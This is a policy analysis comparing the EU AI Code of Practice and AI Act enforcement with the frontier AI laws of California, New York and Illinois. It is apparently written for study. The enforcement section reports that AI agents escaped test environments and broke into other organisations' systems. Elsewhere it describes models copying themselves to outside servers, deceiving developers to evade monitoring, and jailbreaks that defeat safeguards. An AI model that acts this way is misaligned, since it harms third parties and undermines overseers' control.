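The first list of signatories, in August 2025, had about two dozen names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The list of signatories is sometimes confused with a much longer one in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), whose 180 or more organisations signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content.

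### Deciding that a risk is acceptable

Independent experts led the drafting. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and companies, researchers and campaign groups commented on them. Like the Seoul pledge of 2024, the final text covers outside testing and the decision whether to go ahead with a model.

| | Seoul pledge, May 2024 | Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The company sets it | The company sets measurable tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached |
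| Allowance for error | None required | A safety margin |
| When the company must hold back | "In the extreme", if no mitigation keeps risk below the threshold | Whenever it has not determined that the risk is acceptable |
| Activities covered | Development and deployment | Development, release and use |
| Who sees the full reasons | Trusted actors such as home governments, "as appropriate" | The AI Office |
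| Outside testing | Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Required, with two exceptions |

The biggest tightening is in the third row. If a company's safety team can't tell whether its safeguards work, then under the Seoul wording the company can argue that it may continue, because it has not clearly reached the extreme case. Under the Code, it may proceed only after determining that the risk is acceptable, so the team's uncertainty now counts against release.

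The Code is looser elsewhere. The Seoul companies promised not to proceed "at all", but a signatory to the Code must take "appropriate measures" before proceeding and restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". More importantly, the company still writes the test its model must pass. One signatory could set a tier for weapons that might kill a hundred people, while another signatory set one for weapons that might kill thousands, and both tiers could be measurable.

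The Code limits this freedom by requiring a safety margin, which must allow for weak tests, safeguards that fail and abilities that improve after the assessment. For example, a company might decide that a model reaches its cyberattack tier by completing 50 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model completes 41 percent. The company's past tests have underestimated its models by up to 6 percentage points, and it expects better tools to add 5 points after release. Adding both allowances brings the score to 52, so the company has to treat the model as having reached the tier. If it had allowed 3 points for each, the score would have been 47, below the tier. The Code lets the company choose the size of the allowances but requires it to give the AI Office the details.

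Unlike the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic, the measure makes no exception for developers whose competitors are careless. A signatory that lowered its safeguards because a rival had none would still have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable. Competitors do matter under the security commitment, which exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download. That exemption makes sense when the concern is theft, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one.

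### Outside testers

The Act's preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing", which suggests that a company could choose between them. The Code's drafters made external testing the default. In March 2025, the trade association CCIA Europe complained that the third draft still contained burdensome provisions on external risk assessment. The final text kept the requirement but allowed two exceptions.

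A company needs no outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. This spares companies from retesting small variants. However, a reference model can be any model that was on the market before the Code's publication, or one that has since been through the company's full risk assessment. If a slightly better model qualifies as similar and passes that assessment, under the definition it can serve as the reference for the next one. Small increases could therefore add up over several models without an outside test. OpenAI avoids this problem by always comparing with the tools of 2021, and a similar fixed date in the Code would have helped.

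The other exception applies if a company fails to appoint qualified evaluators despite an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is sensible when few people have the skills to test for a given danger. But the exception does not require a shortage of evaluators, and a company that offered poor pay or awkward terms might easily fail to appoint any. Its main obstacle would be having to justify using the exception in the Model Report, which it must give the AI Office for each model.

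Evaluators who do take part should get better conditions than many have had. They must receive adequate time, and under the Code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. By comparison, OpenAI reportedly spent one week on its internal testing of GPT-4o. Evaluators should also have access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The company must report whether and how their input affected its decision, but their findings don't bind it.

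After release, a signatory must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, unless it qualifies as similarly safe. The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it generally may not delay their publications by more than 30 business days. These protections may matter more than the test before release to researchers who worry about losing access after an unflattering finding.

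The AI Office has begun to define who counts as a qualified and independent evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop at which experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposed scoring system. The system would score evaluators on their expertise and their independence from the developer's financial, managerial and operational influence. The office published the report in October as its current view, which may change. But a company that hires a low-scoring evaluator will now find it harder to claim that the wording was unclear. Abbott and colleagues found the same pattern in competition law.

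### "Appropriate", "state of the art" and "acceptable"

The companies at Seoul promised to do several things "as appropriate", and nobody defined the phrase. The Code has a glossary. In it, Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Cost and convenience don't appear in the definition. A preliminary clause adds that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. Two experts can still disagree about what is necessary, but a company can no longer defend a weak test by saying that a better one was expensive. (Smaller companies do get some concessions.)

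The Code defines "state of the art" more demandingly than ordinary speech does. Best practice means the methods that providers of such models accept as the best at a given time, and the state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". The advantage is that the duty becomes stricter as testing methods improve, without anyone amending the text. The drawback is that nobody publishes a list of what currently qualifies, so a company may learn that its method was out of date only when the AI Office objects. Diver's concern about transparency therefore applies in full.

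The glossary has no entry for "acceptable". It defines acceptance criteria circularly, as the criteria that signatories use to decide whether their risks are acceptable. Release depends on that decision, and the Code constrains it almost entirely through procedural requirements.

| Open wording | What limits it |
|---|---|
| Risks are "acceptable" | A detailed justification, including the safety margins, in the Model Report |
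| "Appropriate" trigger points for lighter tests | The company's framework must describe and justify them |
| "State-of-the-art" methods | A record of why the company chose each one, which the AI Office can request |
| Framework updates "as appropriate" | An assessment at least every 12 months, and a changelog for every update |
| Descriptions of test results | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test |

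The Code requires a company to list the foreseeable conditions under which its safety justification would no longer hold, and to update its report if one of them occurs. The company in effect writes a rule for itself, based on facts that others can check. Suppose Example Labs writes that a model is safe to sell because nobody has found a reliable way around its biological safeguards. It would have to list the discovery of such a method as one of these conditions, and if a researcher published one, the company would have to update its report.

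Stated reasons are useful only if somebody reads them in time. A signatory must normally give the AI Office its Model Report by the day it releases the model. It may take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim report and the office considers it to be acting in good faith. Google published its public safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro 16 business days after the model's release, which would have missed even the extended deadline by a day. The deadline for updating a report is vaguer ("within a reasonable amount of time"), except that a company must finish the update before it releases a deliberate change to the model.

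The public gets less information than the regulator. Companies publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. Watchdog groups, which did much of the checking of the earlier pledges, depend under the Code on the AI Office to notice when a company's justification is weak.

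### Turning an offer into an order

Article 93 lets the Commission replace such wording with firmer terms for an individual company. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission may request mitigation measures, or require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company offers commitments in a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding instead of issuing a request.

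Both sides have reasons to settle this way. The company avoids a finding that it broke the law and can propose measures that fit its own systems. The Commission can get exact terms where the Code leaves them open. For example, the Code lists "sandboxes around models" among the protections against models copying themselves to outside systems. A binding commitment could specify which network connections a test environment may have and who must approve any change.

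The Commission also accepted binding commitments from AliExpress in 2025 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The law firm Sorainen reports that the Commission has since found shortcomings in how AliExpress acts against traders who sell illegal products, and has ordered the company to submit an action plan by 20 October 2026. AliExpress may face periodic penalty payments if it fails to comply. Commitments close a case only on the points they cover, so a regulator can still pursue the rest through an ordinary decision.

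Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission may reopen a case if the facts change materially, if the company breaks its commitments or if it gave misleading information. The Act also expressly allows the Commission to fine the company for a breach. By contrast, Article 93 of the AI Act lists no grounds for reopening. The AI Act's article on fines covers failure to comply with a measure "requested" under Article 93, and a company could argue that a measure it offered itself was never requested. That argument might well fail, since the same article also covers infringements of the Act in general. A careful decision would still state the grounds for reopening and the consequence of a breach. It would also need exact terms, since a court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD for being too vague to enforce.

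### The first months of enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines for another year (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It can now obtain information (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), a sequence that 高 (2026) sets out in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026), so a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could owe up to 600 million.

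The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety. The office asked how they prevent humans or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. These topics closely match measures in the Code. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, then a fine if it still doesn't answer.

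Other requests concerned incidents. During the summer, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing the same report, notes that they had already handed over documents voluntarily but the AI Office judged these insufficient. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

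Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It had therefore not yet reached the stage at which a company would offer commitments under Article 93.

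A dispute about the Act's scope could decide these cases. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Constantin cites lawyers who think the exemption covers both incidents because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

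The Code is broader than the exemption would allow. Signatories agree to assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release, and the Commission's guidelines start that lifecycle at the beginning of the large training run. If the lawyers are right, a signatory could break this part of the Code without infringing the Act, and the Commission could not fine it for doing so. The Commission's best reply is probably that a company can't responsibly release a model if it ignored what the model did in testing. That argument works for a model the company later sells, but not for one it keeps to itself.

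Staffing is also a problem. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the research group Pour Demain for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The following month, an open letter from Pour Demain and others argued that the EU needs people who can verify claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. The Code's reliance on stated reasons makes this need more urgent, since finding the flaws in a well-written justification takes expertise.

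Legislators amended the Act as enforcement approached, but mostly outside the rules for general-purpose models. The AI Omnibus of 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on the original date.

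### A framework that anyone may copy

A signatory must still write its own safety framework, and most of the Code's measures describe what the framework should contain but don't supply the sentences. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) supplies many of them. METR wrote it from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, updated it in August 2025 to follow the final Code, and released it into the public domain, so any company can copy it. In Kaplow's terms, sharing the text spreads the cost of drafting a precise rule over everyone who uses it.

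The example is most useful where the Code asks for "measurable" tiers. For cyberattacks, a model reaches METR's tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. For chemical and biological weapons, the tier covers expert-level guidance that significantly improves a non-expert's chances with a weapon capable of killing more than 100 people. Because "significantly" is open to interpretation, METR adds a presumption based on comparison with known models, which is much easier than forecasting deaths. A model counts as reaching the tier, unless later evidence shows otherwise, if it performs about as well on biological risk benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The developers of those three models had already taken precautions because the models might have reached a similar level.

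Each tier has conditions. Before releasing a model in the biological tier, the developer must check the identity of customers who want its advanced biological abilities. It must also verify that thousands of hours of attempts have not produced a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats all the safeguards. The Code requires only that safeguards be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure".

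Some of the numbers are already out of date. One tier applies if a model can more than double the speed of machine learning researchers' work. Anthropic's staff already report a speed-up well above that, so a company that had adopted this definition would probably have reached the tier some time ago. It would then need a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model will not sabotage the company or set off an unsafe acceleration, and a governance board and an outside organisation would have to approve it. The Code would also require the company to define a higher tier, because there must always be at least one that its models have not reached.

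METR revised the example in November 2025 to also cover California's new statute, and added a key showing which sentences derive from which law. The revision also replaced the Code's "appropriate trigger points" with a list. Under this list, the developer runs lighter tests at every doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), after each later phase of training, and before it gives the model new tools or gives new teams access to it. If algorithms stay the same, a training run that grows from 10^25 to 10^26 operations doubles three times, so an auditor could count three such tests.

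Copying the whole document would not make a company compliant. METR warns that it does not believe the example is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels, and the Code requires both. If the example were widely adopted and most providers accepted its methods as the best available, those methods would become best practice, and the state of the art would have to go beyond them. The Code also requires reasons, which depend on the company's own models. METR's list of trigger points, for example, has a bracketed note telling the developer to add a justification.

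## 2025 to 2026: California's statute and its copies in New York and Illinois

The California law that METR worked into its example framework was the state's second attempt to regulate frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024. That bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

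"Reasonable care" is probably the best-known open norm in American law. Courts have applied it to drivers, surgeons and manufacturers for more than a century, but frontier developers had no earlier rulings of their own to consult. Example Labs would have had to guess how much testing a court would later call reasonable, and the first ruling might have come only after a disaster. Supporters could answer that ordinary negligence law already requires reasonable care of everyone, so the bill mostly gave the attorney general a way to enforce it. The penalties were heavy, though: a first violation could cost a developer up to 10 percent of what it had spent on computing power to train the model, so the maximum was at least $10 million for any model the bill covered.

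Critics also worried that the bill's compute threshold would become obsolete, because it would cover routine development but miss smaller models that reached dangerous capabilities with less compute (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Newsom made a similar point in his veto message and asked a group of academics for advice. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. It recommends a "trust but verify" approach and takes no position on any bill. By then, legislators in California, New York and Michigan were writing bills that relied more on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

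### The developer writes the text and the state enforces it

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mainly requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. It lets each developer choose its own level of care and then requires the developer to meet it, whereas SB 1047 would have set the level and left developers to work out what it required.

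The verbs impose different duties. A company that only had to publish a framework could treat it as marketing. "Implement" requires the company to have staff and procedures to carry the framework out, and "comply with" makes it responsible when those staff skip a step. The penalty clause lists failure to comply but not failure to implement, so the attorney general would presumably have to argue that a company with no working procedures had also failed to comply.

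In the terms Abbott and colleagues use for treaties, SB 53 raises obligation and delegation but leaves precision to the company. Suppose a framework promises "appropriate safeguards". In 2024, the company largely decided what that meant. Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the attorney general can argue for a stricter meaning and a court can adopt it. The legislature also instructed courts to construe the act liberally, which should help the attorney general in a close case.

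The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics:

1. Incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices
2. Setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them
3. Applying mitigations based on those assessments
4. Reviewing assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
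5. Using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
6. Updating the framework
7. Protecting unreleased model weights
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. Making sure, through internal governance, that all this happens
10. Managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that get around oversight

This covers five of the nine elements that METR looked for in voluntary policies. It leaves out the timing of evaluations, testing that draws out a model's full abilities, and conditions for halting development. Topic 4 comes close to a condition for halting deployment, but it concerns only a review, not its outcome.

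"Approaches" is a weak verb, because a company that writes "we consult outside experts when we judge it useful" has described an approach to third parties. The act does not require the framework to be adequate, so a developer may release a model that it considers dangerous if its framework allows the release and it reports its assessment honestly. The idea of due care remains only in the act's opening findings, where the legislature observes that collective safety "will depend in part on" it.

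Other parts of SB 53 are proper rules. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model, and a large developer's report must summarise its risk assessments, their results and how far third parties took part. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came 22 days after the release, which would be late under SB 53. Calling the release "experimental" probably wouldn't help, because "deploy" covers making a model available to a third party for use. The law exempts access whose primary purpose is developing or evaluating the model, but that is hard to claim for a free product that anyone can open.

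### Changing the framework and describing it honestly

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act doesn't define "material" or require notice before the change.

That order of events leaves a gap. Suppose Example Labs removes a test from its framework on 1 March, releases a model without running the test on 2 March, and publishes the new framework on 31 March. It has met the deadline, but the attorney general could argue that the old published framework still bound the company on 2 March, since publication is part of the duty. Example Labs would reply that the act expressly allows it to publish the change afterwards. The wording supports either side, and a sentence stating that changes take effect on publication would settle the question. Anthropic's policy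 has a similar rule.

SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. This goes further than the FTC's test for deception, because California's attorney general doesn't need to show that a statement would mislead a consumer. The ban could apply to a briefing for legislators or an interview about safety.

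An exception protects a developer's statements if they were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If Example Labs announces that its model can't help a novice make a weapon, and the test behind that claim later turns out to have had a hidden flaw, the exception should apply. If the company's engineers had reported the flaw a week before the announcement, the executive who made the announcement might still have been sincere, but relying on the test would be hard to call reasonable.

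The exception applies only to the ban on false statements. A company that honestly misreads its own framework and skips a required test has still failed to comply. The act is therefore more lenient toward honest mistakes about the world than toward honest mistakes about what the company promised. This gives developers another reason to word their promises clearly or to make fewer of them.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which depends on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. The act doesn't specify how to count violations. If a developer skips the same required test before each of four releases, the maximum penalty could be $4 million or $1 million.

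SB 53's penalties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A start-up could raise $2 billion and train a model above the compute threshold while earning only $50 million. It would have to publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements, but SB 53 sets no penalty for failing to do so. The attorney general might still act against it under California's unfair-competition law, which treats breaches of other statutes as unlawful business practices.

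### Why a cautious lawyer would promise little

A framework with many precise commitments gives the attorney general more to enforce. Suppose one contains 20 promises that an outsider could check, and the company has a 5 percent chance of breaking each in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of breaking at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. With five such promises, the chance is about 23 percent, though the company that made 20 may well be safer.

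The fines alone explain little of this caution, since the maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that can owe one. A lawsuit would worry the company more, because it could bring internal documents into court and end in a public finding that the company broke its safety promises.

Developers also have some reasons to avoid writing thin frameworks or weakening their promises. The attorney general can penalise a developer for failing to publish a "compliant document", so a framework with almost no content would be risky. Signatories of the European Code already have to write much of the detail for the AI Office. A developer that weakens a promise must also publish its reason, which people who track these frameworks will read.

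Still, there are signs that the incentive is having an effect, such as the looser wording on outside input in OpenAI's framework for legal compliance. A company can try to keep its ambitious promises in a voluntary document and its safe ones in the legal document. Whether that works depends on the act's definition of a frontier AI framework, which covers "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk. A detailed voluntary policy could fit that definition whatever its title, and the attorney general could then try to enforce it. The company would answer that the act refers to a single framework and that it had already identified which document that was.

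*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compares the three state laws. Bailey considers their basic method, mandated transparency, the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That argument is weaker for deadlines, record-keeping and notice of changes, and SB 53 could have specified more of those requirements without predicting how the technology would develop.

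### More than 50 people, in a single incident

Most of the act depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. The bill before legislators in July 2025 set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The enacted version lowered the number of people to 50 and kept the $1 billion threshold.

For a company testing a model before release, the change makes little difference, since nobody can forecast whether an attack would kill 60 people or 110. It matters more after a disaster, when the deaths can be counted. The change also puts the statute's threshold further below those in the companies' own definitions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, deals with deaths in the thousands, so a framework written only for harm on that scale would miss much of what California's statute covers.

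The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The definition excludes information that is available elsewhere in similar form, lawful federal activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

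The act does not define "incident," so "single incident" is harder to apply than the numbers around it. Suppose a model steals $10,000 from each of 200,000 bank accounts over six months, for a total of $2 billion. The thefts are far above the threshold if a court treats them as one incident, but far below it if the court treats each theft as a separate incident.

It does define a critical safety incident, which a developer must report, and there are four kinds.

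| What happens | Harm required | A case that would probably fall outside |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, changes or steals model weights without permission | Death or bodily injury | A foreign spy agency copies the weights and nobody is hurt |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm on the scale of that definition | A model steals $900 million |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | A model copies itself to outside servers and injures nobody |
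| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the behaviour must show materially increased catastrophic risk | A model does this in a test designed to provoke it |

Only the last kind lets the state learn about a danger before anyone is harmed, and the developer is the first to decide whether its qualifier ("materially increased") is met. Several troubling events of 2026 fell outside the definition.

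SB 53 uses a second, broader definition for its whistleblower protections. Under it, theft of model weights counts if it causes any property damage, and the model does not have to exceed the compute threshold. Someone who assesses such risks is therefore among the protected employees even when the company would have nothing to report.

### How three states came to share a text

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, three months before California's became law. Much like SB 1047, that version prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing with legislators to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that, in an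 accompanying memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendment appeared on 6 January 2026 and she signed it on 27 March.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the entire original article and replaced it with a new one, taken mostly from California's statute. The new article also borrows from California's legislative findings, including their praise for AI's contribution to "wildfire forecasting and prevention".

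The replacement also dropped or softened several provisions. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that RAISE originally applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and that the final text adopts California's coverage instead. A heavily funded start-up with little revenue that could have counted as a large developer under the old test no longer does. Maximum fines fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The final text also omits an audit requirement and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, MultiState notes.

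Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The law has a different title from California's SB 53, but its definition of catastrophic risk and its ten topics are almost word for word the same. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, used California's title and changed "CalCompute", the name of the public computing cluster planned in SB 53, to "ILCompute".

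Politicians and lobbyists both wanted this result. Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI adopted a strategy that its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, calls "reverse federalism", in which the company would encourage large states to pass similar laws until they amounted to a national standard. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy*, drawing on a Politico report, describes how the company lobbied in California and New York and then endorsed the Illinois bill, including its audit provisions. After Illinois acted, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) presented the three laws as progress towards a common baseline.

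A company that helps to spread a law has probably decided that it can accept its requirements. OpenAI's support is therefore some reason to suspect that SB 53 is mild, but it isn't proof. Large developers benefit from uniform wording however strict it is, and an analysis by the California Legislature (2025) lists as the bill's sponsors three advocacy groups that want stronger AI safety rules or public oversight (Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project).

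### The three laws side by side

Illinois enacted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The California, New York and Illinois laws all cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and define a large developer as one with revenue above $500 million. They also use the same threshold for catastrophic risk, which is death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. They differ mainly in procedure.

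| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or from facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours from facts supporting a reasonable belief |
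| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Schedule for summaries of internal-use risk | Quarterly, or another reasonable one the developer specifies | Quarterly, or one the office agrees to | Quarterly, or one the agency agrees to |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
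| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

The laws also require developers to notify a suitable authority within 24 hours of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

For ordinary incidents, the deadline can depend as much on when the clock starts as on how long it runs. Suppose engineers at Example Labs find logs at 9 a.m. on Monday that would convince a reasonable person that an incident has occurred, and the company's lawyers formally reach that conclusion at 9 a.m. on Friday. In Illinois the clock starts on Monday, so the report is due by Thursday morning. New York's law joins its two starting points with "or" but omits "whichever is earlier", so the company could argue that its report is not due until the following Monday. California allows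 at least two weeks. A company that always uses the Illinois clock will meet all three deadlines, and it can amend its report when it learns more.

That makes the texts compatible, but meeting the strictest version takes extra work. Three sets of officials will receive the same early and possibly mistaken account, and each may ask different questions about it. Illinois also requires machine-readable summaries of risk assessments, and the annual and biennial registrations will fall due at different times. A company with $500 million in revenue should be able to manage this, but the work will take up the time of people who know the models well, some of whom would otherwise be testing them.

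A few of the differences change what a developer must do. In Illinois, giving outsiders a model primarily for "researching" it isn't deployment, whereas California and New York mention only developing and evaluating. If Example Labs gives a university team early access to study how its model reasons, it may owe a transparency report in California and New York but not in Illinois. New York's requirement to describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" each topic is also stricter. The sentence about consulting outside experts "when we judge it useful" might satisfy California's law but not New York's. Companies will normally publish one framework for the whole country, so New York's wording could improve the framework for readers in every state.

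The texts may also diverge. New York's new office can adopt regulations and consider further reporting requirements, including for information gathered after an incident. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, and must do so every year from January 2027. A definition that is identical in both states today could therefore have two official interpretations in a few years, without either legislature voting.

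Copying has also spread mistakes. All three laws omit a penalty for smaller frontier developers, and all three use the narrow definition of a reportable incident. Illinois also applies that definition to its whistleblower protections, where California uses a broader one. The Illinois law exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30" from the state's freedom of information law, but the section on employees' reports is Section 20. A court would probably correct this obvious error, but an employee deciding whether to report a manager would surely prefer not to depend on that.

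### What the Illinois audit adds

SB 53's biggest gap may be the lack of routine compliance checks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois is the first state to address this. From January 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Illinois law's section on frameworks, transparency reports and false statements.

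The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer published, but the developer may insist on security precautions, such as having the auditor read documents on its premises.

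The report must say whether the company has "substantially complied", list and explain material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. An unfavorable report isn't itself a violation, but it would give the attorney general a signed list of issues to investigate. The company must keep the full version for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

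An auditor can only check whether the company met its obligations, and the company wrote most of them. If Example Labs promises to spend one hour testing each model and spends two, it passes. The audit could strengthen the incentive to promise little, since someone will now check each promise every year. But if a company promises "appropriate testing", the auditor has to decide what counts as appropriate before signing off. If several auditors publish their reasoning, the meaning of vague phrases could become more settled, as it does when courts interpret vague legal standards.

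Nobody yet knows what a competent AI safety audit looks like. The law requires "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but not for AI safety. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) estimates that the delay to 2028 gives people about a year and a half to build the expertise. Illinois also has no accreditation scheme like the one Ayobami proposed, so each developer picks its own auditor, and auditors who want repeat business have a reason to be lenient.

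The drafting has gaps too. A developer must retain an auditor each year, but no clause sets a date for finishing the audit, so a company that hired one in December 2028 might not publish anything until well into 2029. The attorney general may request the report "with redactions", while another section protects any unredacted copy the attorney general holds. Illinois lawmakers evidently thought officials might hold the full report, but did not give them a clear right to it. A company that skipped the audit would owe no more than $1 million for a first violation, which may be less than a thorough audit costs.

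### Whether the template should become national law

Law firms disagreed about how to characterize the three states' laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) called the result "essentially a national framework", while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, saw an emerging patchwork. Both descriptions are fair because the laws share definitions but differ in the provisions added to them.

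There is a good practical case for making the common text federal law. Developers already have to comply with it, and regulators will have learned where it fails. Support for published frameworks is also spreading, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A federal law would cover developers everywhere and could assign an agency with more technical staff than a state emergency office to check them.

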